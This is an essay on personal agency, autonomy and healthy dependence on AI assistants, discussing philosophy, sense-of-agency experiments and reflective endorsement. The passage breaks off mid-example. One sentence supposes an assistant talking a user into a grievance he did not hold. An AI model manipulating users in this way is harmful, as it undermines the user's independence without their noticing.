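# Healthy coexistence with powerful AI and the preservation of personal agency

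## Agency, autonomy and the feeling of being in control

Healthy coexistence with AI means that people use systems that do many things better than they can and still direct their own lives. Most of these systems are assistants, which answer, advise or act for a particular user. People ask them for a route, a computer program, a difficult email or an opinion on whether to leave a job, and the answer is often better than the one they would have reached alone. The worry is what people lose when this becomes the normal way of getting things done. That worry is older than computers, and E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is about people who can no longer control the machine they built to serve them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists risks to human autonomy and effects on the labour market as the systemic risks of general-purpose AI.

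Philosophers, psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers all work on the problem, but they do not always mean the same thing by "agency", "autonomy" or "control".

### Three cases, and three words for leaning on a tool

A driver follows satellite navigation across the city where she lives. She steers and watches the traffic, but she has not worked out a route herself in years.

A programmer tells an AI assistant what a piece of software should do. The assistant writes the code, and the programmer runs it, looks over parts of it and passes it on to his employer.

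A third person has not spoken to his brother for a long time. He tells an assistant what happened between them, the assistant writes a letter, and he changes a few words and posts it.

All three rely on a tool. Reliance is using a tool's output as a basis for belief or action on a given occasion. Dependence is an ongoing condition in which a person could not do something, or not do it well, without the tool. When the driver lets the device guide her down streets she knows by heart, she relies on it without depending on it. The programmer may depend on his assistant even on days when he doesn't use it, because he could not write this software himself. If he lost that ability, or never gained it, because the assistant always did the work, this is called deskilling.

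Overreliance is the mistake of following a tool's output on a particular occasion when the output is wrong and one's own judgment or a check would have done better. A driver who follows her navigation device past a sign saying that the road is closed has overrelied on it. If the device sends her to a bridge that closed ten minutes ago and no sign says so, she has not overrelied, because nothing she knew or could easily have checked would have served her better. A count of how often people accept wrong answers therefore does not measure overreliance on its own. Dependence does not imply overreliance either, since a programmer who could not have written the code may still test every part of it.

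Delegation goes further than reliance because it means having another party make a decision or carry out an action on one's behalf. The driver takes advice but still does the driving, while the programmer and the letter writer hand over most of the work and do the last step themselves.

### One without the others

Agency is the capacity to form aims, choose between options and act effectively on the choice. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a test of how far AI assistants support their users' agency, similarly defines it as "the capacity for a person to willfully shape their future" by acting. A movement that is not guided by the person's aims or norms, such as the jerk of an arm in a Parkinson's spasm (an example borrowed in the paper), is not an exercise of agency.

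Agency also comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide it into seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible acts, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner has several of these to a small degree. They call the seventh "autonomy", in the engineering sense of an autonomous vehicle, which is different from personal autonomy.

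A person has autonomy when she governs her life by values and reasons that are her own. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns whether anything stops a person from acting. Autonomy depends on whether the desires behind the act are authentically hers. A person can be autonomous in general but not in one part of her life, like a smoker who runs her own affairs but cannot stop smoking.

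People can depend on others and still be autonomous. Feminist philosophers have been especially critical of the ideal of the self-made man, and their "relational" accounts start from the observation that people learn to direct their lives from parents, teachers and friends. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, retells Marilyn Friedman's example of Paul Gauguin, who left his family to paint. Admirers saw his departure as an expression of autonomy, although his art arguably depended on the support his family had given him. If relying on others is compatible with autonomy, then relying on a machine must involve some more specific problem before it reduces autonomy.

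The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's actions and their results. This experience can be mistaken, so a person can have it without having agency or autonomy. A person can also have either of those alone.

The Deferential Wife, a character invented by the philosopher Thomas Hill and discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites his guests and moves to a new city for his job. She has agency because she makes choices and carries out her plans. But she tends not to form interests or values of her own, so many philosophers deny that she is autonomous. This is disputed, because on Harry Frankfurt's account a preference is autonomous if the person identifies with it wholeheartedly, and she seems to. If she is not autonomous, and also experiences everything she arranges as her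 husband's doing, she has agency without autonomy or the feeling of being in control.

A patient under anaesthetic whose surgeons follow instructions she wrote the week before is in the opposite position. For an hour she cannot choose, act or feel anything, yet her own values determine what happens to her. Not everyone would call this autonomy. Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person must have actual power over how she lives. In an example that Lee reports, even a slave who freely chose slavery and is content with it is therefore not autonomous.

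Stage magic produces a sense of agency without actual agency. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) is about forcing, in which a magician steers a spectator towards one card, or arranges for the same result whatever she picks. She seems to choose freely and feels in control. When the result is fixed, her choice doesn't affect the outcome and her reasons don't explain it.

### Measuring the feeling

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask participants, after the event, how much they felt in control or how much they caused the result. Their ratings record a considered judgment. *Self-reflection, sense of agency, and underlying neural correlates* describes a consistent bias in such self-reports, in which people overstate their own agency, especially when their actions turn out well. This bias is a problem when studying AI systems, because people use them to get good results.

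Intentional binding is the usual indirect measure of the feeling of agency. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002 that when people deliberately press a key and a tone follows, they perceive the press and the tone as closer together in time than they were. When the movement is involuntary, they perceive the two as further apart than they were. Some experimenters ask participants to watch a fast clock hand and report where it was at the press or at the tone, while others ask them to estimate the interval. If the true interval is 1,500 milliseconds, and a participant estimates 1,200 after acting and 1,500 after only watching, the binding is the 300-millisecond difference between the estimates. Researchers interpret a larger difference as a stronger feeling of agency.

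Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, took the method out of the keypress-and-tone laboratory and into a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, supervised a plane on a set path. When another aircraft appeared in the way, someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds a message announced whether the conflict was resolved, and the participant estimated the delay. The experimenters varied how much of the work the autopilot did:

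| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Full automation | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

Each participant did nine trials at each level, and after each set rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each increase in automation, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings. Both effects were large (partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation a factor accounts for, was 0.69 for the delay estimates and 0.79 for the ratings). Within individuals, the two measures had a strong negative correlation, averaging −0.84.

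At the three levels of automation where the person pressed the button, the final act was the same, but the delays felt longer the less the person had contributed beforehand. Berberian and colleagues concluded that choosing and planning contribute to the feeling of control, as well as the final movement. A programmer who approves code that he neither designed nor wrote is in a similar position. However, the study is small, and each person's correlation rests on four points. At the shortest delay, automation made no reliable difference. Under full automation nobody pressed anything, so participants timed the gap from a light and a sound instead of from their own action.

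*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Coyle and colleagues on computer assistance. In that experiment, a low level of assistance did not weaken people's sense of agency, but a high level did, even when the assistance helped them reach their goals.

Their own two experiments are closer to the use of an assistant, in that a person gives an instruction and a computer carries it out. In the first, run online, participants pressed either the spacebar (a general command) or one of four arrow keys (a specific one), and the computer responded in a synthetic voice, which stood for its action. The second used a game to make the outcome meaningful to the players, and collected ratings as well as time estimates. By the binding measure, people felt agency over the computer's first response to their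 command but not over the final outcome. When asked, however, they said they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their command had been specific. Feeling and judgment, which had moved together in the flight simulator, therefore diverged when people gave commands. Neither experiment used a language model, but a vague request followed by a long chain of automatic steps has the same structure as the arrangement in which people had least reason, on either measure, to think "I did that".

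Intentional binding is a less reliable measure of the sense of agency than its early users hoped. Toida collects findings that it also occurs between mechanical causes and their effects and does not always differ between voluntary and passive movement. Part of the effect may come from the feeling that one event caused another, even when no agent is involved. The decrease reported in *Intentional binding decreases during learning* is odd for a measure of agency, since people who perform better tend to report more control. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found that binding tracked the sense of agency when two people coordinated their movements, but not when a person coordinated with a computer.

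Toida's deeper objection would hold even if binding worked perfectly. Binding links an act to its outcome, but not the choice to the person who made it. A spectator who has been steered to a card by a magician might still show normal binding between reaching for the card and turning it over. The driver might too, at every turn of a route that someone else chose for their own reasons.

### Whose letter is it?

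With language models, researchers have often asked about authorship instead. They usually measure psychological ownership, which *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes as the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of creative writing with AI, summarizes earlier findings that people feel less ownership of a text when they write less of it, and that suggestions of whole paragraphs may improve the writing while weakening that feeling. Research cited in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) also found that people felt less ownership when they edited the AI's writing than when the AI edited theirs.

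People can claim to be the author of a text without feeling that it is their own. Fiona Draxler and colleagues had people write postcards with an AI assistant. When the assistant wrote the whole message, participants felt little ownership of it, yet they did not name the AI as author. The researchers call this the AI Ghostwriter Effect. Participants were also more willing to claim authorship of text written with an AI's help than of text written with a human's help. The man with the estranged brother would probably sign his letter without hesitation and still feel that it was not quite his. But these studies rely on ratings, and a postcard matters less than a reconciliation, so we can infer little from them about how strong his discomfort would be or whether he would be right to feel it.

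### What autonomy requires

Whether he would be right depends on what makes a choice a person's own. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives three conditions for an autonomous life. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists them as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

The first is the capacity to form plans and carry them through. The programmer loses some of this capacity if he no longer understands his own product well enough to decide what it should do next. The second is having real alternatives. Raz's example is a man trapped in a pit with enough to eat, who can make only trivial choices, such as when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. An assistant can narrow the options, for instance when the driver sees only the routes the device displays, but it can also widen them. The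 letter writer may have been unable to begin for years, and a draft gives him a choice he did not have before.

Independence means freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. A navigation company would violate it by secretly sending drivers past the shops of paying advertisers, even if the routes were quick. An assistant would also violate it by talking the letter writer into a grievance he did not hold, which is an instance of what researchers call situational disempowerment. In both cases, the user might notice nothing, and their sense of agency could remain intact.

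Catriona Mackenzie's more recent account separates autonomy into three dimensions rather than treating it as one property with one test. *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie* (Penczek, 2024) breaks these dimensions down into seven conditions.

Mackenzie, drawing on Raz, describes self-determination as having the freedom and opportunities to make choices that matter in one's life. It depends on a person's circumstances. A programmer loses some self-determination if his employer sets deadlines that nobody could meet without an AI assistant, because he can then no longer choose to code by hand, however skilled he is.

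Self-governance has two parts, an identity that is authentically one's own and the competence to live by it. An AI assistant can damage self-governance without removing any of a person's options. Suppose a man has an assistant draft a letter of apology to his brother. If the draft apologises in a tone he would never have chosen, and he keeps it because it reads well, the letter expresses someone else's idea of remorse.

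Self-authorization is the least familiar of the three. It means regarding oneself as having the authority to decide and to speak for oneself. It requires being answerable for one's reasons, having attitudes such as self-respect and self-trust, and being recognised by others as a person who can decide. The brother may call and ask, "What did you mean by the part about Dad?" A sender who does not know, because he never meant anything in particular by it, has lost some self-authorization. So has a programmer who cannot tell a colleague why the code works as it does, or a driver who no longer trusts her sense of direction even where it is good. The driver's loss is easy to miss because she still has the ability, even though she no longer treats it as a reason to choose one turn over another.

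Mackenzie holds that people have each dimension to a degree, and that one can affect another. For example, if a programmer keeps failing to answer for his work, his colleagues may stop asking him. Penczek objects that the seven conditions describe how autonomous a person is but do not settle whether a particular decision was autonomous. He would also require that the decision cohere with the person's practical identity, roughly the values and commitments by which people understand themselves. A man who meets all seven conditions in his life at large can still post a letter that does not fit him, while a letter he hardly wrote a word of may say just what he has wanted to tell his brother for years.

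## Dependence a person would endorse on reflection

One way to judge whether a dependence is healthy is to ask what the person would think of it after careful thought. Anthropic adopted this test in January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its AI assistant, Claude, should behave and which the company also uses to train Claude. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write, "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." Their example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. That person should get the code without a lesson.

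The same passage makes exceptions if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is not in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Askell and Carlsmith contrast this with media built to hold people's attention, which can serve short-term interests at the expense of long-term ones.

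The passage therefore contains two standards: what a person would endorse and what is in their genuine interest. These usually agree, and the difficult cases for the test are those where they do not.

### Wanting what one wants

The test resembles an account of free will that Harry Frankfurt published in 1971. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire without the volition if he wants to feel a craving for the drug, so that he can understand his patients, but does not want the craving to make him take it.

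Frankfurt compared three addicts who take the same drug. The unwilling addict wishes he did not want the drug, and when he takes it, he feels moved by a force that is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. If it faded, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*. The third is a "wanton", Frankfurt's term for someone who has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on.

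People who use assistants heavily can have any of these attitudes. A woman who has an assistant write all her emails may wish she could stop, be glad of the help, or never have thought about it. The constitution's test is what a person *would* endorse, so it applies to her even if she has never thought about it.

A willing addict endorses his addiction. As Scanlon explains, the addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but he does not have free will, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. A person who endorses their dependence on an AI assistant can have the same problem if they could not give it up after changing their mind.

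John Christman added a condition about how a desire formed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes his 1991 version, in which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

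*Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes Christman's later account of autonomy in full. This account requires that a person be able to act on her basic values and commitments and think critically about them. It also requires that she would not feel alienated from them if she reflected at length on how they arose. Christman describes alienation as "feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it".

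Christman requires only that a person not be alienated from her dependence, which is easier to satisfy than endorsement. A driver can dislike needing her navigation device and still accept that need as part of her life, just as she may accept that she is impatient. Christman wanted a standard that ordinary people with mixed feelings could meet. Quante replies that he made it too weak. If only deep alienation counts, the condition excludes only people too divided to present a settled sense of themselves to others, and many less divided people may still not be living by their own values.

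### The argument for the test

The constitution states the test without a full argument. A reconstruction needs at least these steps:

1. Each person is entitled to decide which abilities to keep and which tasks to leave to a tool.
2. What a person would endorse on reflection is a better guide to her values than what she wants at the moment.
3. When she reflects, she can know what the dependence gives her and what it costs her.
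4. Her judgment is her own, and is not itself a product of the dependence.
5. A dependence that she would endorse under these conditions is acceptable for her, and one that she would not endorse is unacceptable.
6. Therefore, a dependence is acceptable for a person if, and only if, she would endorse it on reflection.

The entitlement to decide is the usual reason for objecting to paternalism, which is interfering with people against their will for their own good. Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised August 2025) explains that such interference treats people as unable to judge what is good for them. But the entitlement only covers matters that mainly affect the person deciding. When a programmer passes on code that he cannot check, other people bear the consequences of its faults, and his endorsement does not commit them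 to accepting it.

People's judgments on reflection may not be a better guide to what they value than the desires they reject. Marilyn Friedman imagined a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. If the second desire has authority over the first, she should try to become more obedient. Friedman thought the woman might be more autonomous if she listened to her reluctance. Similarly, a programmer may keep wanting to work out a difficult function himself but regard this as self-indulgent because he has absorbed his company's ideal of speed. On reflection he endorses leaving the function to an AI assistant, but his wish to do it himself may be better evidence of what he values.

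Going up another level does not help, because if a second-order desire needs a third-order desire to approve it, the third needs approval too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual reply, which is to add conditions on the reflection itself, such as being free of distorting influences and having the right kind of history. The argument for the test then depends heavily on its fourth step, that the dependence has not shaped the judgment.

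### Sour grapes

In a fable by La Fontaine, a starving fox sees ripe grapes that he cannot reach and declares that they are too green. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable to argue against the view that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. The fox would say he loses nothing if others keep him from the grapes, but only because he cannot have them. Elster called preferences that adjust in this way adaptive preferences.

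Dependence on AI can change the opinions a person uses to judge that dependence. Suppose a programmer can no longer write software unaided and concludes that writing code was always drudgery. If losing the ability caused him to think this, his opinion is poor evidence that the loss did him no harm.

But adjusting to one's circumstances is often sensible. Elster contrasted the fox with people who knowingly shape their wants to fit their options, which he called character planning. A programmer who realises he will never have time to be good at both coding and design may decide to care about design. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that the difference is whether the cause of the preference has to stay hidden from the person who holds it. The fox could not keep believing the grapes are sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach.

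Colburn calls such influences covert, and gives the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film. Viewers think they want ice cream because it is delicious. A viewer who learns of the trick may still want some, but then she must either have another reason for wanting it or treat the desire as an unwanted craving. People can also want food or sleep without knowing what caused the desire, but an influence is not covert in this sense just because someone hasn't noticed it.

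One way to check an endorsement is to tell the person what may have caused it. Someone could point out to the programmer that he began to find coding dull around the time he stopped being able to do it. If he can answer that he had been trying to move into design for years, his endorsement is more credible. The check is imperfect because people are good at finding reasons after the fact.

*In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that a person's own appraisal of a preference can distinguish the good ones from the bad. This is a fair warning against dismissing everyone who has adapted. But it gives limited support to the endorsement test, because a person's appraisal is itself in doubt when the dependence may have shaped her.

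Another reply is to ask the person before she adopts the tool. A student who has not yet used an assistant for her essays can say whether she would accept leaving university unable to write one. Her answer cannot result from a dependence she does not yet have, but it may still be mistaken, because she has not experienced the alternative. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be objectionable from one point in a person's life and unobjectionable from another, because some experiences transform people. A driver who once dreaded losing her sense of direction may find ten years later that she doesn't miss it. It is not obvious why her earlier view should take priority over her later one.

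A programmer who relies on an AI assistant could work without it for a month to find out what he can still do and whether he enjoys it. The first few days would mostly show him how inconvenient it is. If he has lost the ability to work alone, he has good reason to want the assistant back even if he regrets the loss, so wanting it back does not prove that he endorses the dependence.

We can ask a person whether she approves of depending on an AI tool before she adopts it, while she uses it, and after a month without it. None of these times is neutral, but the three answers together are more informative than any one of them. If she approves all three times, the dependence is unlikely to have produced her approval. If her answers differ, either her values have changed or she has learned something, and deciding which answer to trust takes further argument. Approval during use is the weakest evidence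 by itself, since users sometimes approve of conversations that disempower them.

### Losses that people do not notice

A person whose judgment is unbiased may still not know what she is losing. A driver who relies on a navigation device, for example, can gradually stop learning her way around the city without ever deciding to, and as long as the device works, she has no reason to notice what she can no longer do.

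The test depends on what a person would say if she thought about her dependence, so it is meant to apply even if she never has. Colburn also requires only a disposition to endorse. In his example, a talented geneticist and pianist spends her life looking for a cure for cancer without ever consciously weighing this against a career in music. It would be odd to deny that the choice was hers.

But reflection that never happens is a weak basis for approval. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Politics of Persons*, where Christman published the later version of his account, objects that someone who has never asked what a good life is could count as fully autonomous. If the reflection is only hypothetical, other people can also do it for her and declare her autonomous without asking her. The reviewer finds this hard to reconcile with Christman's insistence that people should be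 able to speak for themselves.

An assistant that applies the constitution's test has to estimate from a short request for code what the user would endorse on reflection, though the user may never have considered the question. It will give lessons to people who only wanted the code if it often guesses that they want to learn, but if it always assumes they don't, it will supply any dependence they ask for.

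It is also unclear how much the imagined person should know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for theories that base moral obligation on hypothetical reflection, and it also applies here. If we imagine the driver as she is, her judgment will reflect her ignorance and mistakes, but if we imagine her as perfectly informed and reasonable, this idealised person may reach a judgment that the actual driver would reject. Calling that judgment her endorsement would disguise someone else's opinion about what is good for her. A more modest test is to tell the actual driver about the main drawbacks, give her time to think, and ask her. This gives us her own answer, though it can be wrong.

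### Contented servants and resentful patients

Critics of accounts like Christman's often imagine a contented servant who is well informed, reflects without distortion, and endorses a life of obedience. Oshana's contented slave is an extreme case. These critics conclude that endorsement is not enough for autonomy, and that a person must also have certain values or a certain amount of power over her life.

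The standard reply is that such a requirement limits autonomy to people whose way of life fits a particular political outlook. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, adds that the conditions for authentic endorsement are strict, and that the victims of oppression in these examples may not meet them. That is plausible for someone whose circumstances prevent her from reflecting at all, but it does not address the case of a servant whose endorsement meets the conditions.

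A person might let an AI assistant choose his job, his flat and his friends, understand what he has given up, and be happier than before. His dependence passes the test of whether he would endorse it on reflection. Anyone who thinks directing one's own life is good in itself will regard that result as a mistake, but someone who thinks only the user's own values matter will not.

A compromise is to require that he be able to take the decisions back. This would give him an ability the willing addict lacks, without telling him how to live. Christman does not think autonomy requires the ability to abandon a commitment, because some commitments, perhaps including a mother's attachment to her child, define people so completely that they could not reject them. Few people are that attached to a commercial product, so it is reasonable to require that they be able to give up their dependence on an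 assistant.

A man with kidney failure may resent needing dialysis several times a week, even though it keeps him alive. If a dependence is acceptable only when the person endorses it, his seems unacceptable.

Perhaps he resents the illness. He may endorse dialysis when he compares it with the alternative he actually has instead of with being healthy. Christman's weaker standard also helps, because the man can dislike the treatment without wanting to repudiate it. But some patients understand all of this and still want to stop. A doctor can respect such a patient's refusal without agreeing that the treatment was bad for him. Endorsement is therefore a better guide to how others may treat a person than to what is good for that person. An assistant that follows the test will mostly avoid imposing its own idea of a good life on users, but some of the forms of dependence it accepts may still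 be bad for them.

### Dependence as a normal part of life

The patient may also be judging himself by a mistaken ideal of self-sufficiency, which Alasdair MacIntyre rejected in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). Humanum Review's *I Am My Animal Body* quotes his view that disability is "a matter of more or less", in both severity and duration. Everyone moves up and down this scale over a lifetime, often unpredictably. A man on dialysis is at a different point on it from his doctor, who needed care as an infant and may need it again at the end of life.

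Like the relational accounts of autonomy, MacIntyre holds that people learn from others how to think for themselves. According to a 2000 review of *Dependent Rational Animals*, he thinks adults still need discussion with other people to understand and correct their reasoning. In a passage quoted on the website For Work / Against Work, he concludes that to flourish, people need both the virtues that make them independent reasoners who can answer for themselves and the virtues that enable them to acknowledge how much they depend on others.

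MacIntyre goes further than the relational accounts by treating the acknowledgement of dependence as a virtue. This also has practical value. A programmer who admits that he needs his AI assistant can plan for when it is unavailable and tell his employer which parts of the code nobody has examined. If he is ashamed of needing it, he is more likely to hide that he does.

MacIntyre's argument removes a reason for thinking that dependence on AI is always bad, but it does not show that such dependence is good, because he is writing about relationships in which people both give and receive. A woman whose parents care for her may later care for them or for someone else. The driver has no such relationship with her navigation device. A good teacher tries to make the pupil less dependent, whereas a company that charges for an assistant has a financial reason to keep its customers. An assistant does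 some of what MacIntyre thinks adults need from one another when it criticises a user's reasoning, but not when it gives answers in place of that reasoning.

### How young adults describe their own dependence

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, August 2026) reports a survey about AI dependence of 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used an AI chatbot at least once a week. The researchers recruited them through a newsletter for interns and through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Between June and August 2025, participants completed an online questionnaire that asked them to define AI dependence in their own words and describe whether they or someone they knew had it. The questionnaire also included rating scales from earlier research. The researchers then sorted the written answers into themes.

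Of the 290, 74 agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent. Participants associated dependence with three things:

- **Chronic use:** turning to a chatbot frequently and for almost everything.
- **Efficiency:** using it to save time and effort.
- **Delegation:** handing over learning, decisions, or the handling of emotions and relationships.

The people who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length did not reliably distinguish the groups. Participants also described feeling that abilities such as critical thinking were fading, and some had lost confidence. One sometimes felt "almost helpless" without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn new things without one.

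Some participants resemble Frankfurt's addicts. One is close to the unwilling addict, having turned to chatbots too quickly while knowing it would probably be better to do the work unaided. Another felt somewhat dependent but explained that they did not expect to need the coursework later and used a chatbot to "just get it over with".

On average, the 74 disagreed with the statements in existing scales of AI dependence, including "I rely too much on AI chatbots", although less strongly than the others. Milton and colleagues infer that the scales, many of which borrow from research on addiction, do not capture what young people mean by dependence. It may also be that many people consider themselves dependent without thinking that they depend *too much*, which the endorsement test allows for. But the same group strongly agreed that they used chatbots to improve their abilities. Anyone who wants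 to improve their abilities but feels them fading has a reason to object to the dependence by their own standards. This case is also one of the constitution's exceptions.

The study did not test anyone's skills, so it cannot confirm that the declines people felt were real. The sample was not representative of young adults, and short written answers give less detail than interviews. People may also have described their habits flatteringly. A direct trial of the endorsement test would have to ask people to weigh the gains and losses of their dependence and decide whether they would keep it, and the questionnaire did not do this.

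### The programmer's answer

One participant, a programmer, had moved from writing code to reviewing code that a chatbot wrote. The programmer had noticed their coding skills beginning to atrophy, but also described pressure to move faster, which meant that spending hours on a problem unaided had "a low return on investment".

A programmer whose AI assistant writes most of his software may be glad never to type routine code again, yet alarmed that he could not write the program himself or tell whether it works. Before deciding whether he endorses his dependence, he would first have to consider each of these separately, because a general approval of "using AI" would hide the differences between them.

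Someone who only wants a small program to organise a club's membership list would readily endorse relying on AI to write it. He never wanted to be a programmer, he loses no ability he cares about, and a lesson would waste his time. This is the kind of case the constitution describes.

Endorsement is harder to judge when someone spent years learning the craft he now relies on an assistant to do. If his younger self would have been dismayed by this dependence, he should ask what changed his mind. Perhaps he discovered that he prefers design, or perhaps he stopped valuing the craft because he was losing the ability to practice it. His approval may also assume that he can still do more of the work himself than he really can. Working without the assistant for a few weeks would test that assumption, though it would not settle why he changed his mind.

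Pressure from his employer raises a different problem. He knows about the pressure, so it is not a covert influence, and preferring the assistant may be entirely rational given his deadlines. But he may be endorsing it only as the best option available to him. He can test this by asking whether he would still work this way if he had more time. If he would not, his complaint is mainly about the deadlines, and changing the assistant's behaviour would not resolve it.

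Even if he endorses the whole arrangement, he does so only for himself, and the people who use his software have not endorsed it. Whether he or they should trust code he cannot check is a separate question.

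## Trusting answers one cannot check

Neither the programmer nor the people who use his software have examined the evidence that it works. The users believe it does, though most of them could not read its code. He believes it too, because an AI assistant wrote the code and the parts he looked at seemed fine.

People have to rely on others for most of what they believe, a condition called epistemic dependence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists some of his own beliefs of this kind, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all.

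### Believing on authority

Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe what one cannot check. Suppose a doctor has good reasons to think that a patient's irregular heartbeat is harmless, and the patient has good reasons to think that the doctor has them. The patient's belief is then rational, even if he could not carry out the tests, judge the results or follow an explanation of them. In Hardwig's view, the patient's reasons are evidence that the doctor knows what she is talking about, but not evidence about the heart itself. One could object that a good doctor's word is evidence about the heart. Hardwig replies that this matters little, because the patient's reasons depend on the doctor's reasons either way.

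His main argument is that it would be absurd to call believing things on authority irrational. People in a complex society collectively know far more than any one of them could learn, so if such belief were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

Hardwig argues against Immanuel Kant's rule that one should think for oneself. Someone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs, so "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Hardwig says that a patient whose doctors disagree has a difficult choice, but should not read up a little and make his own diagnosis.

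The patient still has to recognise a competent doctor. He might spot an obvious quack, but he would usually need a doctor's knowledge to confirm a subtler suspicion. Hardwig suggests asking other experts, for example several physicians who know the local cardiologists. The patient still depends on experts, but he is better informed about whom to trust. If he has no way of finding out who the experts are, he cannot rationally defer to them.

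Hardwig defines experts by their sustained inquiry into a subject. A patient can learn about a doctor's inquiry without judging the doctor's conclusions. Users of an AI assistant rarely know anything comparable about how it reached an answer, but they can know how often its answers have been right. Hardwig's argument for trusting experts therefore applies to AI mainly through the assistant's track record.

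Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, says that once a person has found an authority, she should let the authority's belief replace her own reasons rather than weigh it alongside them. Suppose a man thinks his rash is an allergy and a dermatologist tells him it is a fungus. If he weighs his hunch against her diagnosis, he will sometimes follow the hunch, and he will usually be wrong when he does.

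Zagzebski adapts this from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. The replacement is justified if the person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski considers this compatible with autonomy, because the person uses her own judgment to decide whom to believe, and even calls believing on authority "a demand of conscientious self-governance."

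In his stricter 2021 version, Thomas Grundmann argues that once people learn what an authority believes about a question, they should stop using their own reasoning as evidence on it. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes him and objects that this way of describing experts and laypeople fits the idea of a natural hierarchy of intelligence and can easily seem to justify one. If an AI system became the authority on most subjects, everyone would be a layperson on those subjects.

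### The doctor and the encyclopedia

Askell and Carlsmith apply a similar idea to AI in the part of Claude's constitution on preserving "epistemic autonomy", roughly people's ability to reason and form beliefs well. They write that people can reasonably depend on a good doctor, an encyclopedia or an expert even when they cannot easily verify the information, as long as the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to how reliable it is.

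Someone can trust a reliable source without having a good reason to trust it. Two people might read the same accurate encyclopedia entry, one trusting it because specialists write the entries and the publisher corrects mistakes, the other because it looks impressive on the shelf. Both have a true belief, but if the publisher dismissed the specialists, only the first reader would have a reason to reconsider her trust.

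This test can give a different result from asking what a person would endorse on reflection. A man might think carefully about relying on an assistant for medical information and approve of it, while being badly mistaken about how often it is right. His reliance would then fail this test even though he endorses it.

Readers can rely on an encyclopedia without testing it themselves. Askell and Carlsmith describe healthy dependence as requiring an "epistemic ecosystem" in which people's trust in AI responds to whether the AI deserves it. Patients can trust a doctor they have never met largely because of examinations, licences and complaints procedures. Independent testing and public reports of failures could do the same for AI. The constitution sets this kind of trust as an aim, but experiments are needed to find out whether people actually trust AI more when it is more reliable.

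### When checking makes the answers worse

Suppose a woman has 100 questions to answer and would get 70 of them right on her own. She asks an AI assistant all of them and checks every answer. She catches half of the AI's errors but also rejects 5% of its correct answers. Whenever she rejects an answer, she works the question out herself and is right 70% of the time. Sometimes she arrives back at the answer she rejected.

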